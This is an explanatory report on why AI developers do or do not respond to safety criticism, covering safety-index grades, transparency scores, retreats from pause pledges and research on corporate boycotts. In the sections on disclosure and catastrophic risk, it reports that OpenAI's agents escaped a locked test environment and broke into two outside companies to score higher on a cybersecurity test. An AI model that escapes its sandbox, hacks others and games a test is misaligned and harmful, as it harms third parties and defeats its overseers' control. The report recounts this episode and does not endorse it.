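# Why some AI developers respond to reputational criticism and others do not

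## AI developers, their safety critics and the kinds of response

An AI developer is a company that trains large artificial intelligence models and sells access to them. As the models have grown more capable, researchers, campaigners, journalists and public officials have accused the leading developers of testing too little before release, withholding test results, or racing to build systems that nobody knows how to control. Safety criticism is any public claim that a developer's models or practices endanger people.

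Critics can rarely stop a release, but they can alarm the people a company depends on. An engineer may turn down a job offer, a customer may cancel, or a regulator may open an inquiry. A channel is a group whose reaction to criticism harms the company in this way. Channels differ a good deal between companies, and so do the companies' responses. Some developers have published documents, amended contracts or delayed models after criticism, while others have ignored or attacked their critics.

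### The five developers

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and is run by Sam Altman. It has no corporate parent and is preparing to list its shares. Subscriptions and access to its models bring in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Sarah Friar, the finance chief, said the newer advertising business was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday rush, a pace that EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) treated as possibly short-lived. Ahead of the listing, OpenAI reportedly wants its staff to work on short-term revenue instead of winning more users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

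Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. The company sells the Claude models, and more than half of its revenue comes from business customers and the programming tool Claude Code, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. It has no parent company either. It listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, an unusual legal form for a listed company. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The filing also states that its seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

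Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which Alphabet owns. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, leads it. The laboratory builds the Gemini models, which Google puts into its search engine and other products and sells to businesses through its cloud service. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own for investors to sell, and anyone who wants to hurt it commercially can only do so by hurting Google's business.

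Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns most of its revenue from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, hired Alexandr Wang in 2025 to lead a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division's best-known product is Muse, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, reports that Muse launched in the United States on September 8, 2026, and that Meta planned capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, nearly double the year before. The basic version of Muse is free, and the more capable versions cost $20 or $100 a month, according to Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*.

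Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI on February 2, 2026 (Fortune, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal*, 2026). SpaceX went public in June, and its filing for the share sale showed that xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, with growth coming from X and Grok subscriptions, advertising and data licensing (*xAI burned $6.4B last year*, 2026). Much of the revenue came from Musk's other businesses (Bloomberg, *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI*, 2026). SpaceX also rents out computing capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026), who have no particular reason to care how Grok behaves.

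### The critics and their demands

Academics and campaign groups often work together. Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the developers on safety. The seven panelists for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth campaign group Encode.

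Much of what such critics want concerns two kinds of document. A system card, or model card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe how it tested the model for safety and what it found. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Because a framework contains promises about future models, critics can accuse a company of breaking its word as well as of publishing too little in its system cards.

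The institute's recommendations show how specific the demands can be. It asked xAI to build a substantial safety team and test for a wider range of dangerous capabilities. It asked Google DeepMind to say which internal body can halt a release without the executives' consent, and OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It asked Anthropic, the best-graded company, to restore a promise to pause development that the company had weakened in the third version of its RSP.

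Former employees have a different kind of authority because they have seen the work from inside. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026 with public warnings. Current employees also criticize developers. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. This criticism was unusual because the signatories faulted a race that included their own employers as well as rivals, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A demand that the target helped to draft probably harms the target less than one it would have refused to sign.

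Journalists supply many of the facts that other critics rely on, and independent commentators read the companies' documents closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic's filing played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Legislators and state governments can also write their demands into law or take them to court. In December 2026, New Mexico sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX over sexual images of real children that it says Grok produced. The state alleges that the defendants ignored warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

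### A scale of responses

A company can respond to criticism in roughly six ways, ranging from conceding nothing to making a concession it cannot easily reverse.

The lowest level of response is silence. xAI was the only one of the five developers that submitted no answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey.

The next kind of response is counter-attack, which gives the critic no more than silence does and may do the critic serious harm, but shows that someone noticed the criticism. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars a person from speaking badly of the company. A former xAI engineer sued in June 2026 over harsher treatment, alleging that the company had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety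 Concerns* (2026).

A prosocial claim is a public statement of good works or good intentions that answers criticism without conceding it. Zuckerberg made one on September 15, 2026, when leaders of other laboratories were calling for a joint slowdown. He argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). In *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'*, Kanchwala reports that Zuckerberg also said Meta had held Muse back for additional checks and works with outside evaluators. The reply presents Meta as careful while rejecting what the critics had asked for.

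A company that responds with disclosure gives critics information they can use against it. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Publishing this gave outsiders a documented failure to cite, which prosocial claims do not, though it did not by itself make any model safer.

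The two highest steps are concessions, in which the company changes what it does in the direction its critics asked for. A partial concession meets some of the demand. By early February 2026, with Grok under investigation in the European Union over sexualized images, xAI said it had restricted users' ability to edit images, according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Acquires xAI in $1.25 Trillion Merger* (2026), but the company kept the image feature itself.

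Binding or lasting change is the rarest response. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Within days OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promise. A written release that former staff already hold would be much harder for a company to withdraw than a policy would be to rewrite.

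### Three tests of a response

An episode's place on this scale is often open to dispute, because companies describe their own conduct generously and critics like to take credit. For any supposed response, it helps to ask whether the company's conduct changed, whether the criticism caused the change, and whether the change lasted.

Zuckerberg said Muse was delayed for extra checks. On the first question, that is a change in conduct if it happened as he described, though holding a product back to fix its faults may also be ordinary engineering. The checks evidently missed a lot. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg in November 2026, describes internal posts in which Meta employees reported that Muse had sent them messages apparently meant for other people. One man who used it to check the weather for fishing received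 the balances of two bank accounts that were not his.

It is harder to establish whether criticism caused a change. Critics had wanted OpenAI to slow down for years, but according to Axios, Altman said it was the break-in at Hugging Face that forced the company to pause its own model training. Legal requirements can also explain changes that critics demanded. All five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks in the period before the 2026 index, but the Future of Life Institute observed that American and European compliance deadlines were approaching at the same time. Criticism is more likely to be the cause when a change matches a particular demand, follows it closely and comes before any law requires it. OpenAI's 2024 release of former employees from non-disparagement agreements meets all three conditions, and few other episodes do.

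Even the most responsive companies do poorly on the third question. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came near a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies can argue that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, and the employees who signed the 2026 petition accepted as much when they wrote that no single laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Even if that reason is sound, anyone who had counted the original pledges as concessions would have to stop counting them.

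### Catastrophic risks and present harms

Safety criticism of AI companies covers two largely separate subjects. Some critics fear catastrophes that have not happened, such as the loss of human control over AI systems or their use in an attack that kills very many people. Others point to harm that products are already doing, such as producing fabricated sexual images of children or leaking users' private data. The Future of Life Institute grades the two subjects separately, which is useful because a company can do passably on one and fail the other.

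A present harm has victims, who can sue, testify or talk to a reporter. New Mexico could sue over Grok because it says that real children in the state appear in the images. Nobody can yet bring such a suit over a future catastrophe, which weakens Zuckerberg's argument that liability gives companies enough reason to be careful. Criticism about catastrophe has to work mostly through people who already find the danger credible, many of whom are AI researchers.

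A company may therefore respond to one kind of critic and neglect the other. xAI restricted Grok's image editing, but the institute's reviewers found no evidence that it was engaging with the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic, by contrast, led the index overall, but the same reviewers criticized it over present harm from its military work, including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

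At Meta, the mismatch appeared within a week. Four days after Reuters reported the stray bank balances, Wang warned on X that humanity might lose control of AI far more capable than itself and urged the industry to leave its "default path" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The warning did not help the users whose messages had gone astray, nor did it commit Meta to slowing down. Zuckerberg had again rejected a coordinated slowdown the month before, according to Forlini.

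Some events prompt both kinds of criticism. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company and did, on a small scale, what people worried about loss of control had predicted. Making the test environment more secure would answer the first complaint. Critics who saw the break-in as a warning about far more capable systems want slower development, and would see that fix as a partial concession at most.

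## How the developers score on safety practice and on answering questions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, and Meta and xAI have always been at least half a point behind. In the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic scored 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. No developer got a grade above C+, and xAI got a failing grade.

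These scores measure how careful and open a company is, but a company could earn a good grade without ever having changed its practices in response to criticism. The index can still help show how companies respond to critics, because the institute repeats it and gives each company written advice, so outsiders can check which companies followed the advice.

### How the institute grades

The 2026 edition covered nine companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models and how the models perform on safety benchmarks. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence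 came from public documents. In April the institute also emailed the companies 35 questions about things they rarely publish, nearly half of them about protection for whistleblowers.

The seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew well. Each reviewer decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

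Small differences in score mean little because there are so few reviewers and no fixed weights. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. Over that period, two of the eight reviewers left and a new one joined, which could easily move an average that far.

### Meta and xAI change places

In December 2025, Meta was the only American company in the index that had not answered the survey (Kulp 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). By July 2026, Meta had answered and risen from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had not answered and had fallen from fourth to seventh.

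The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition*. Each cell shows a company's score and whether the company answered that edition's survey.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13, no | 2.64, no | 2.67, yes | 2.66, yes |
| OpenAI | 1.32, no | 2.10, yes | 2.31, yes | 2.28, yes |
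| Google DeepMind | 1.55, no | 1.76, no | 2.08, yes | 2.01, yes |
| Meta | 0.65, no | 1.06, no | 1.10, no | 1.32, yes |
| xAI | 0.75, yes | 1.23, yes | 1.17, yes | 0.65, no |

Meta's change in rank makes its improvement look larger than it was. In December 2025 only 0.07 points separated xAI in fourth place from Meta in sixth, so a small gain was enough to move Meta past both xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Meta gained 0.22 points, less than half of the 0.52 that xAI lost. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that answered neither survey, lost slightly more than xAI.

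Answering the survey does not explain all of the changes in the companies' scores. Every company that had earlier refused to answer scored higher in the edition in which it first did, and xAI's score fell when it stopped answering. But Anthropic gained half a point in July 2025 without answering. The direct effect of answering is also small. In 2024, if a company didn't answer, the Future of Life Institute lowered its transparency grade by one step, such as from C to C-, which takes only about 0.05 off the overall score.

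The indirect effect is probably larger, because answers give the reviewers evidence in other domains. In 2026, for example, Meta and Google DeepMind got some credit for whistleblower rules they had not published in full, partly because they described the rules in the survey. In information sharing, Meta rose from D- to D+ and xAI fell from C to D. Judging by the letter grades, those changes account for nearly half of Meta's overall gain and about a third of xAI's overall loss.

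Meta's safety work seems to have changed too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta published a more detailed safety framework and tested its models more, and the reviewers saw a different attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the company changed leadership. But Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. The institute had just added indicators on serious incidents and military use to that domain, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety.

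xAI's record is stranger, because until 2026 it was the only one of the five that had answered every survey. In 2024 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta merely pointed the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. xAI's replies that year were remarkably frank. When the Future of Life Institute asked whether it had a safety team, xAI wrote "Not yet but interviews starting". It answered a question about watching for dangerous capabilities during training by saying that its models were not yet advanced enough for this to apply. The reviewers gave it an F for risk assessment and a C for transparency, where Anthropic got a D+.

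So a company can neglect safety and still be willing to talk about it. It is unclear why xAI stopped answering. Its new owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares to the public when the survey arrived in April, and a company in that position may not want to volunteer information about its weaknesses.

### What the companies did with the advice

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each to publish a full whistleblowing policy, the rules under which employees can report dangers without punishment. OpenAI had already published one, but only after journalists exposed the company's restrictions on what former employees could say.

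This is close to an experiment, because all four developers received the same demand at once. By December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had described its policy to the institute and promised a public version. It had published one by July 2026, which counts as a concession on the scale of responses. Google DeepMind and Meta had offered only disclosure, by describing their rules in the survey or publishing related material such as a harassment policy. xAI had done neither, which counts as silence.

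The institute's advice may not have been the cause. In the meantime, California passed a law requiring developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, which gave companies preparing for it their own reasons to put their internal rules in order. But Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the institute, told Kulp that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and he cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of improvement.

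Meta's choices suggest that a developer's response to criticism depends partly on how binding the requested concession is. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the survey and to sign the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta completed the survey but still had not signed the code. Signing creates obligations that regulators can hold a company to, while completing the survey commits it to nothing the following year, as xAI demonstrated. xAI, which has a worse reputation for cooperation, had signed the code's chapter on safety and security. Ranking the two companies by willingness to cooperate would therefore give different results for the survey and the code.

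In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark said the survey was affecting discussions inside the companies and that growing participation "shows that they care." Participation rose from one of the five developers in 2024 to two in July 2025 and four that December. It then stopped growing, as Meta joined but xAI left.

Answering can expose a company to criticism, however, because the institute publishes the replies. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI disclosed two things that a company concerned only with its grade might have withheld. It acknowledged that no written policy requires it to tell any outside body about a serious incident, and that outsiders had finished testing a model only after employees had been using it widely for some time. The reviewers advised OpenAI to assess the risks of such internal use before it begins.

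The pattern of replies to journalists is different again. When Euronews (2025) asked the companies about their December grades, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had replied by the time it published, but the others had not, including Anthropic, which had the best grade.

### Other measures of openness and kept promises

A separate team of academics from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT has scored AI companies on transparency since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. Many of these indicators have little to do with danger. They include the sources of a model's training data, the energy used to train it and the number of people who use it.

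xAI tied for last place with 14 points out of 100, while IBM came first with 95. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Meta had lost 29 points since 2024, about half its score, against 14 for OpenAI, 6 for Google and 5 for Anthropic. Wan and colleagues had rewritten many of the indicators, so the losses partly reflect a harder test, but everyone took the same test and Meta fell furthest of the four. In 2023 it had been the most transparent of the six companies that the team has assessed every year. By 2025 it was the least.

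The researchers suggest that the large developers scored so similarly because they want to avoid a humiliatingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If that is right, the risk of public embarrassment pushes companies to meet a minimum standard of openness but little more. xAI's score would then mean that this pressure does not work on a company that can tolerate coming last. This is a conjecture from one set of scores, and the researchers note that a company's score depends heavily on how much effort it puts into dealing with them.

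The team asked every company to prepare its own transparency report. Google, Meta and OpenAI did, but Anthropic and xAI did not, so the researchers collected the information on those two themselves. That same year, Meta cooperated with the academics and ignored the Future of Life Institute, while xAI did the reverse. All five developers have turned down at least one of the two projects at some point. Refusing a questionnaire is therefore poor evidence on its own that a company does not care what critics think, since it may have judged that particular critic not worth the trouble.

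The two indexes also measure openness differently. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a C for information sharing, the same grade as Google DeepMind, despite xAI's very low score on the academics' transparency index. The institute's indicators include answering its survey and publishing system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot. xAI had done some of both, but it had disclosed very little of the information the academics were looking for.

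Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored at least 60%. xAI did not sign the commitments, so this measure does not apply to it.

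A company may have kept its promise and still scored low in this study because it never wrote about what it did. Meta and ten other companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that firms may keep quiet about such measures for security reasons. The study also can't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior, because some may already have been doing what they promised.

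At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five developers promised to publish a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had one by December 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta and xAI followed within the next year.

Most of these measures place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, and most of those that include xAI place it last. They do not settle the order of the top three, since OpenAI led the White House study but came second to last among the six companies in the transparency team's long-running comparison. The agreement between the three projects is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Two researchers worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, and the institute used the transparency scores as one of its indicators in 2024.

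### Objections to the institute's grades

The institute campaigns as well as grading AI companies. Its announcement of the December results, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), quoted Tegmark complaining that American AI companies are less regulated than restaurants and lobby against binding safety standards. Axios noted that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's worries, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

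Some of the indicators reflect those interests directly. One of the ten information-sharing indicators records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, for which the institute gathered signatures, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company's refusal to endorse a ban on its own work is weak evidence that it is secretive. The indicator barely separates the five developers, because none of their leaders signed.

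If the reviewers were alarmed about AI in general, they would give every company a lower grade, but the ranking would not change much. They could also favor companies whose leaders talk about catastrophe as they do, which would help Anthropic most. The transparency index is a partial check on that bias because few of its indicators concern catastrophe. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed everything OpenAI did except rewards for people who report flaws and a policy on keeping user data, and that it also disclosed things OpenAI did not. The institute's panel is therefore not the only evidence for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

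The French company Mistral, which came last in July 2026, objects to the index's method. It releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it told Axios that the index penalizes this approach. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. The reviewers consider this a real danger, and in 2024 they criticized Meta for releasing the weights of its best models because malicious users could strip out the protections. But Mistral also lost marks for not publishing the safety framework it had promised at Seoul, and a company can write one even if it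 releases its weights. The objection also does little to help xAI, whose worst failings in the index were the sexual images that Grok produced and its lack of any evident safety team.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that it often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. This matters most for xAI in 2026, when the reviewers had no survey answers to use. Its score may have fallen partly because they could not count any work it did out of public view, though xAI could have described such work if it wanted credit for it.

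### The retreat from pause pledges

The five developers' grades differ clearly, but the companies with the highest grades have not kept all their promises. At Seoul, all five promised to set conditions for pausing development if they could not manage the risks. All except xAI have since backed away from their pledges.

Developers have weakened their safety commitments in different ways, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what its rivals do. OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor behaves differently, and Google DeepMind has in effect canceled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The institute's reviewers said that Meta had also backslid. xAI deserves no credit for being absent from this list, because nothing in its framework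 links a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

In the same period, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all spoke in favor of being able to pause. Each wanted other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time and under terms that everyone could verify, and none offered to go first. When the institute asked for whistleblowing policies, Anthropic had gone further than Google DeepMind and Meta. But on pausing, where meeting critics' demands could mean losing the lead, all three moved away from the critics, as OpenAI did.

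The grades barely reflect this. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026. The reviewers considered the new document the most detailed in the industry, with clear definitions and provision for outside review, and on balance they graded it higher than the version with the stronger promise.

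## What research on boycotts and protests says about which firms give way

Five AI developers are too few to show why some companies yield to critics and others do not. Activists have boycotted and picketed large American companies for decades, over issues from dolphin deaths to racially offensive advertising, which has given sociologists and management scholars hundreds of cases to study. None of their studies concerns AI, and few of the activists wanted a company to halt its main business. But the studies offer evidence about which firms are vulnerable, and a theory of how firms and activists anticipate each other.

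### Soft and hard targets

The theory comes from David Baron, a political economist at Stanford's business school. His *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (2016) models what he calls private politics, in which activists pressure firms directly instead of asking the government to regulate them. The firms in his model range from soft targets, which outside pressure can easily hurt, to hard targets, which it can hardly hurt.

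Citizens in the model give money to activists, who watch the firms and can campaign against any whose practices they dislike. A campaign is more likely to succeed if the firm is vulnerable and its practices are bad. Activists therefore expect to gain more from targeting a vulnerable firm than a less vulnerable one. Each firm must choose its practices before it knows whether an activist will target it. It can carry on as before or self-regulate by voluntarily improving its practices.

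Activists can't bind themselves to leave a well-behaved firm alone, so a firm that wants to be safe from a campaign has to improve until an activist who has already chosen it as a target would rather accept its practices than fight. A fairly hard firm needs to improve only a little, because a campaign against it was never very attractive. A soft firm has to improve much more, and some soft firms decide that this costs too much. They risk a campaign and improve only enough to make it less likely to succeed. The hardest firms change nothing and maximize their profits, because no campaign against them would be worth an activist's money.

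In this model, activists can't target every firm they threaten. This lowers each firm's risk of being targeted, but it also gives activists leverage, because the threat leads many firms to improve their practices even though activists would never have got around to targeting them. Baron thinks this deterrence may matter more than the campaigns themselves. A stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns because more firms improve in advance. If a company faces no campaign, its practices may be good, or activists may consider it too hard a target.

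Radical activists can threaten firms that are harder targets than those moderates can threaten, and firms have to concede more to keep the radicals away. An AI developer would have to give up far less to satisfy a critic who wants its test results published than one who wants it to stop training new models.

Activists can sometimes influence a firm that resists direct pressure by targeting the companies it deals with. According to Baron, when some firms would have taken too many resources to attack or were too secure to care, activists began to target their suppliers and distributors, often successfully. An AI developer depends on chip makers, data centers, app stores and businesses that build its models into their own products. It may also sell something besides AI, and activists could target those customers too. A campaign against xAI, for example, could put pressure on the companies that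 rent computing capacity from SpaceX.

Baron's model describes a new market for activism, in which neither firms nor activists have a reputation yet. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, an earlier paper by Baron and Diermeier (2007), models a single encounter between an activist and a target, in which reputation matters a great deal. A firm known for fighting back may persuade activists to look elsewhere, while a firm known for giving in becomes a more attractive target. So a chief executive who refuses a reasonable request that would be easy to meet may be acting rationally, since the refusal may discourage the next critic.

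### When boycotted firms concede

Brayden King, a sociologist who teaches management at Northwestern University, has done much of the statistical work on boycotts. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005 and asked which companies gave the boycotters something they wanted. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention. This effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently fallen.

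About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) found a similar rate, 22.4%, among 210 boycotts of large American firms between 1993 and 2009. Both figures probably exaggerate how often boycotts work, because both samples include only boycotts that attracted some press coverage, and coverage seems to produce concessions.

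Some of the concessions were generous. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* describes a 2001 boycott of Toyota by Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and also announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. But an advertisement is easy to withdraw. The most common grievances in King's data were religious, at 23% of boycotts, followed by racial discrimination at 13% and the environment at 11%. Only 9% concerned problems with a product, the category closest to a complaint that an AI model is unsafe.

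Lost sales do not seem to explain why firms concede. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King said that the typical boycott has little effect on revenue. People keep buying out of habit, and many boycotters were never customers, such as animal rights activists who boycott KFC. Raconteur (2025) reports some evidence of a short-lived effect on sales, and its Starbucks example shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a company's losses. Activists took credit when Starbucks lost $11 billion in market value in 2023, but financial analysts mostly blamed investors' worries about foot traffic in its stores.

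King argues that a boycott threatens a company's reputation, and that a company whose reputation has just suffered is less able to withstand more damage. But the evidence is a correlation. Journalists may write more about a boycott when the company already looks likely to give in, in which case the company's weakness would cause some of the coverage.

### Publicity and share prices

Investors react to bad publicity. King and Sarah Soule, a sociologist then at Cornell, looked at 342 protests against listed companies that *The New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market. On average, share prices fell by between 0.4% and 1% more than expected, according to a news release from BYU, where King then worked. The 1% figure covers all the protests. The 0.4% figure is probably the better estimate,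 because it leaves out protests that coincided with other important company news, such as a merger or an earnings report.

The share price fell by another tenth of a percent for each paragraph the newspaper printed about the protest. Neither the number of protesters nor the number of organizations behind them made a clear difference. A boycott did not add to the fall either, but only 7% of the protests included one, so this was a weak test. King concluded that investors were responding to new information about the company and were not expecting an immediate loss of revenue.

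BYU illustrated the result with a blockade of freight trains in Ontario in April 2006. *The New York Times* gave the story 13 paragraphs, and the railway's shares fell 5.8% further than expected by the end of the next trading day. That drop was much larger than the 1.3% implied by the average effect of a tenth of a percent per paragraph.

Companies that were rarely in the news suffered more, presumably because investors had more to learn about them. By that reasoning, one more critical story should do little harm to a developer that is in the news every day. This partly supports the inoculation hypothesis, that companies react less to a new scandal if they have already survived many. But the number of protests a company had faced in the previous five years did not change how investors reacted, and King's boycott study suggests that a recent setback makes a company more likely to concede.

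In his later work, King separated two kinds of harm. Market disruption makes it harder for a company to get or use resources such as revenue, and he measured it by the fall in the share price. Mediated disruption reaches the company through third parties, mainly journalists, who damage its image. A falling share price attracts slightly more coverage, and further coverage pushes the price down again. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) reports that, in 133 boycotts targeting 177 firms, share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement and by about 0.7% for each further day of national coverage.

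When a boycott was announced against firms near the top of *Fortune* magazine's annual list of admired companies, their share prices did not suffer at first, but they then received 4.4 times as much coverage as firms not on the list. King advised such companies to concede early, before the publicity overwhelmed them, and thought that less admired firms ran a smaller risk by holding out.

By 2017 King was less sure. Activists on the left and right were announcing so many boycotts that no single controversy held the public's attention for long, and he told Northwestern IPR that a targeted company might do better to "wait it out." If he is right, the results from 1990 to 2005 may overstate how much pressure a critic can create today. AI developers face constant criticism on many subjects at once, which should make waiting even more attractive.

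### Good works in place of concessions

A firm that does not want to concede can still try to repair its image. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, examined 221 cases in which a publicly traded firm faced a boycott between 1990 and 2005. They counted each firm's prosocial claims, which are press releases advertising good works such as disaster relief or support for education, in the six months before the boycott and the six months after.

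The boycotted firms' average number of claims rose from 2.42 to 3.37. To check whether companies in general were making more claims, McDonnell and King matched each firm with one that was not facing a boycott but had a similar size, reputation and number of earlier claims. The matched firms made slightly fewer claims in the second period than in the first. None of the boycotted firms' press releases mentioned the boycott, and their typical announcement did not involve a larger donation than before or include a partner organization more often.

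Firms made more prosocial claims when a boycott received more publicity, with each additional newspaper article raising the rate of claims by about 12%. But the effect depended on how many such claims the firm had made before the boycott, a pattern that McDonnell and King call threat amplification. Firms that had made none responded in much the same way however much coverage the boycott received. Among firms that had made three, those facing heavy coverage were more than twice as likely to respond with a burst of claims as those facing light coverage.

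The other pattern, which they call buffering, concerns firms with excellent reputations. Among firms that had made no claims before the boycott, the most admired were the most likely to make at least four afterward, with a probability of 8% against less than 1% for firms outside the *Fortune* list. Among firms that had made ten claims beforehand, the order was reversed, with a probability of a little over 50% for the most admired firms and nearly 70% for the unlisted ones. McDonnell and King think that admired firms with a long record of advertised good works feel protected by it. They also mention an equally simple explanation, that such firms gain little from another announcement.

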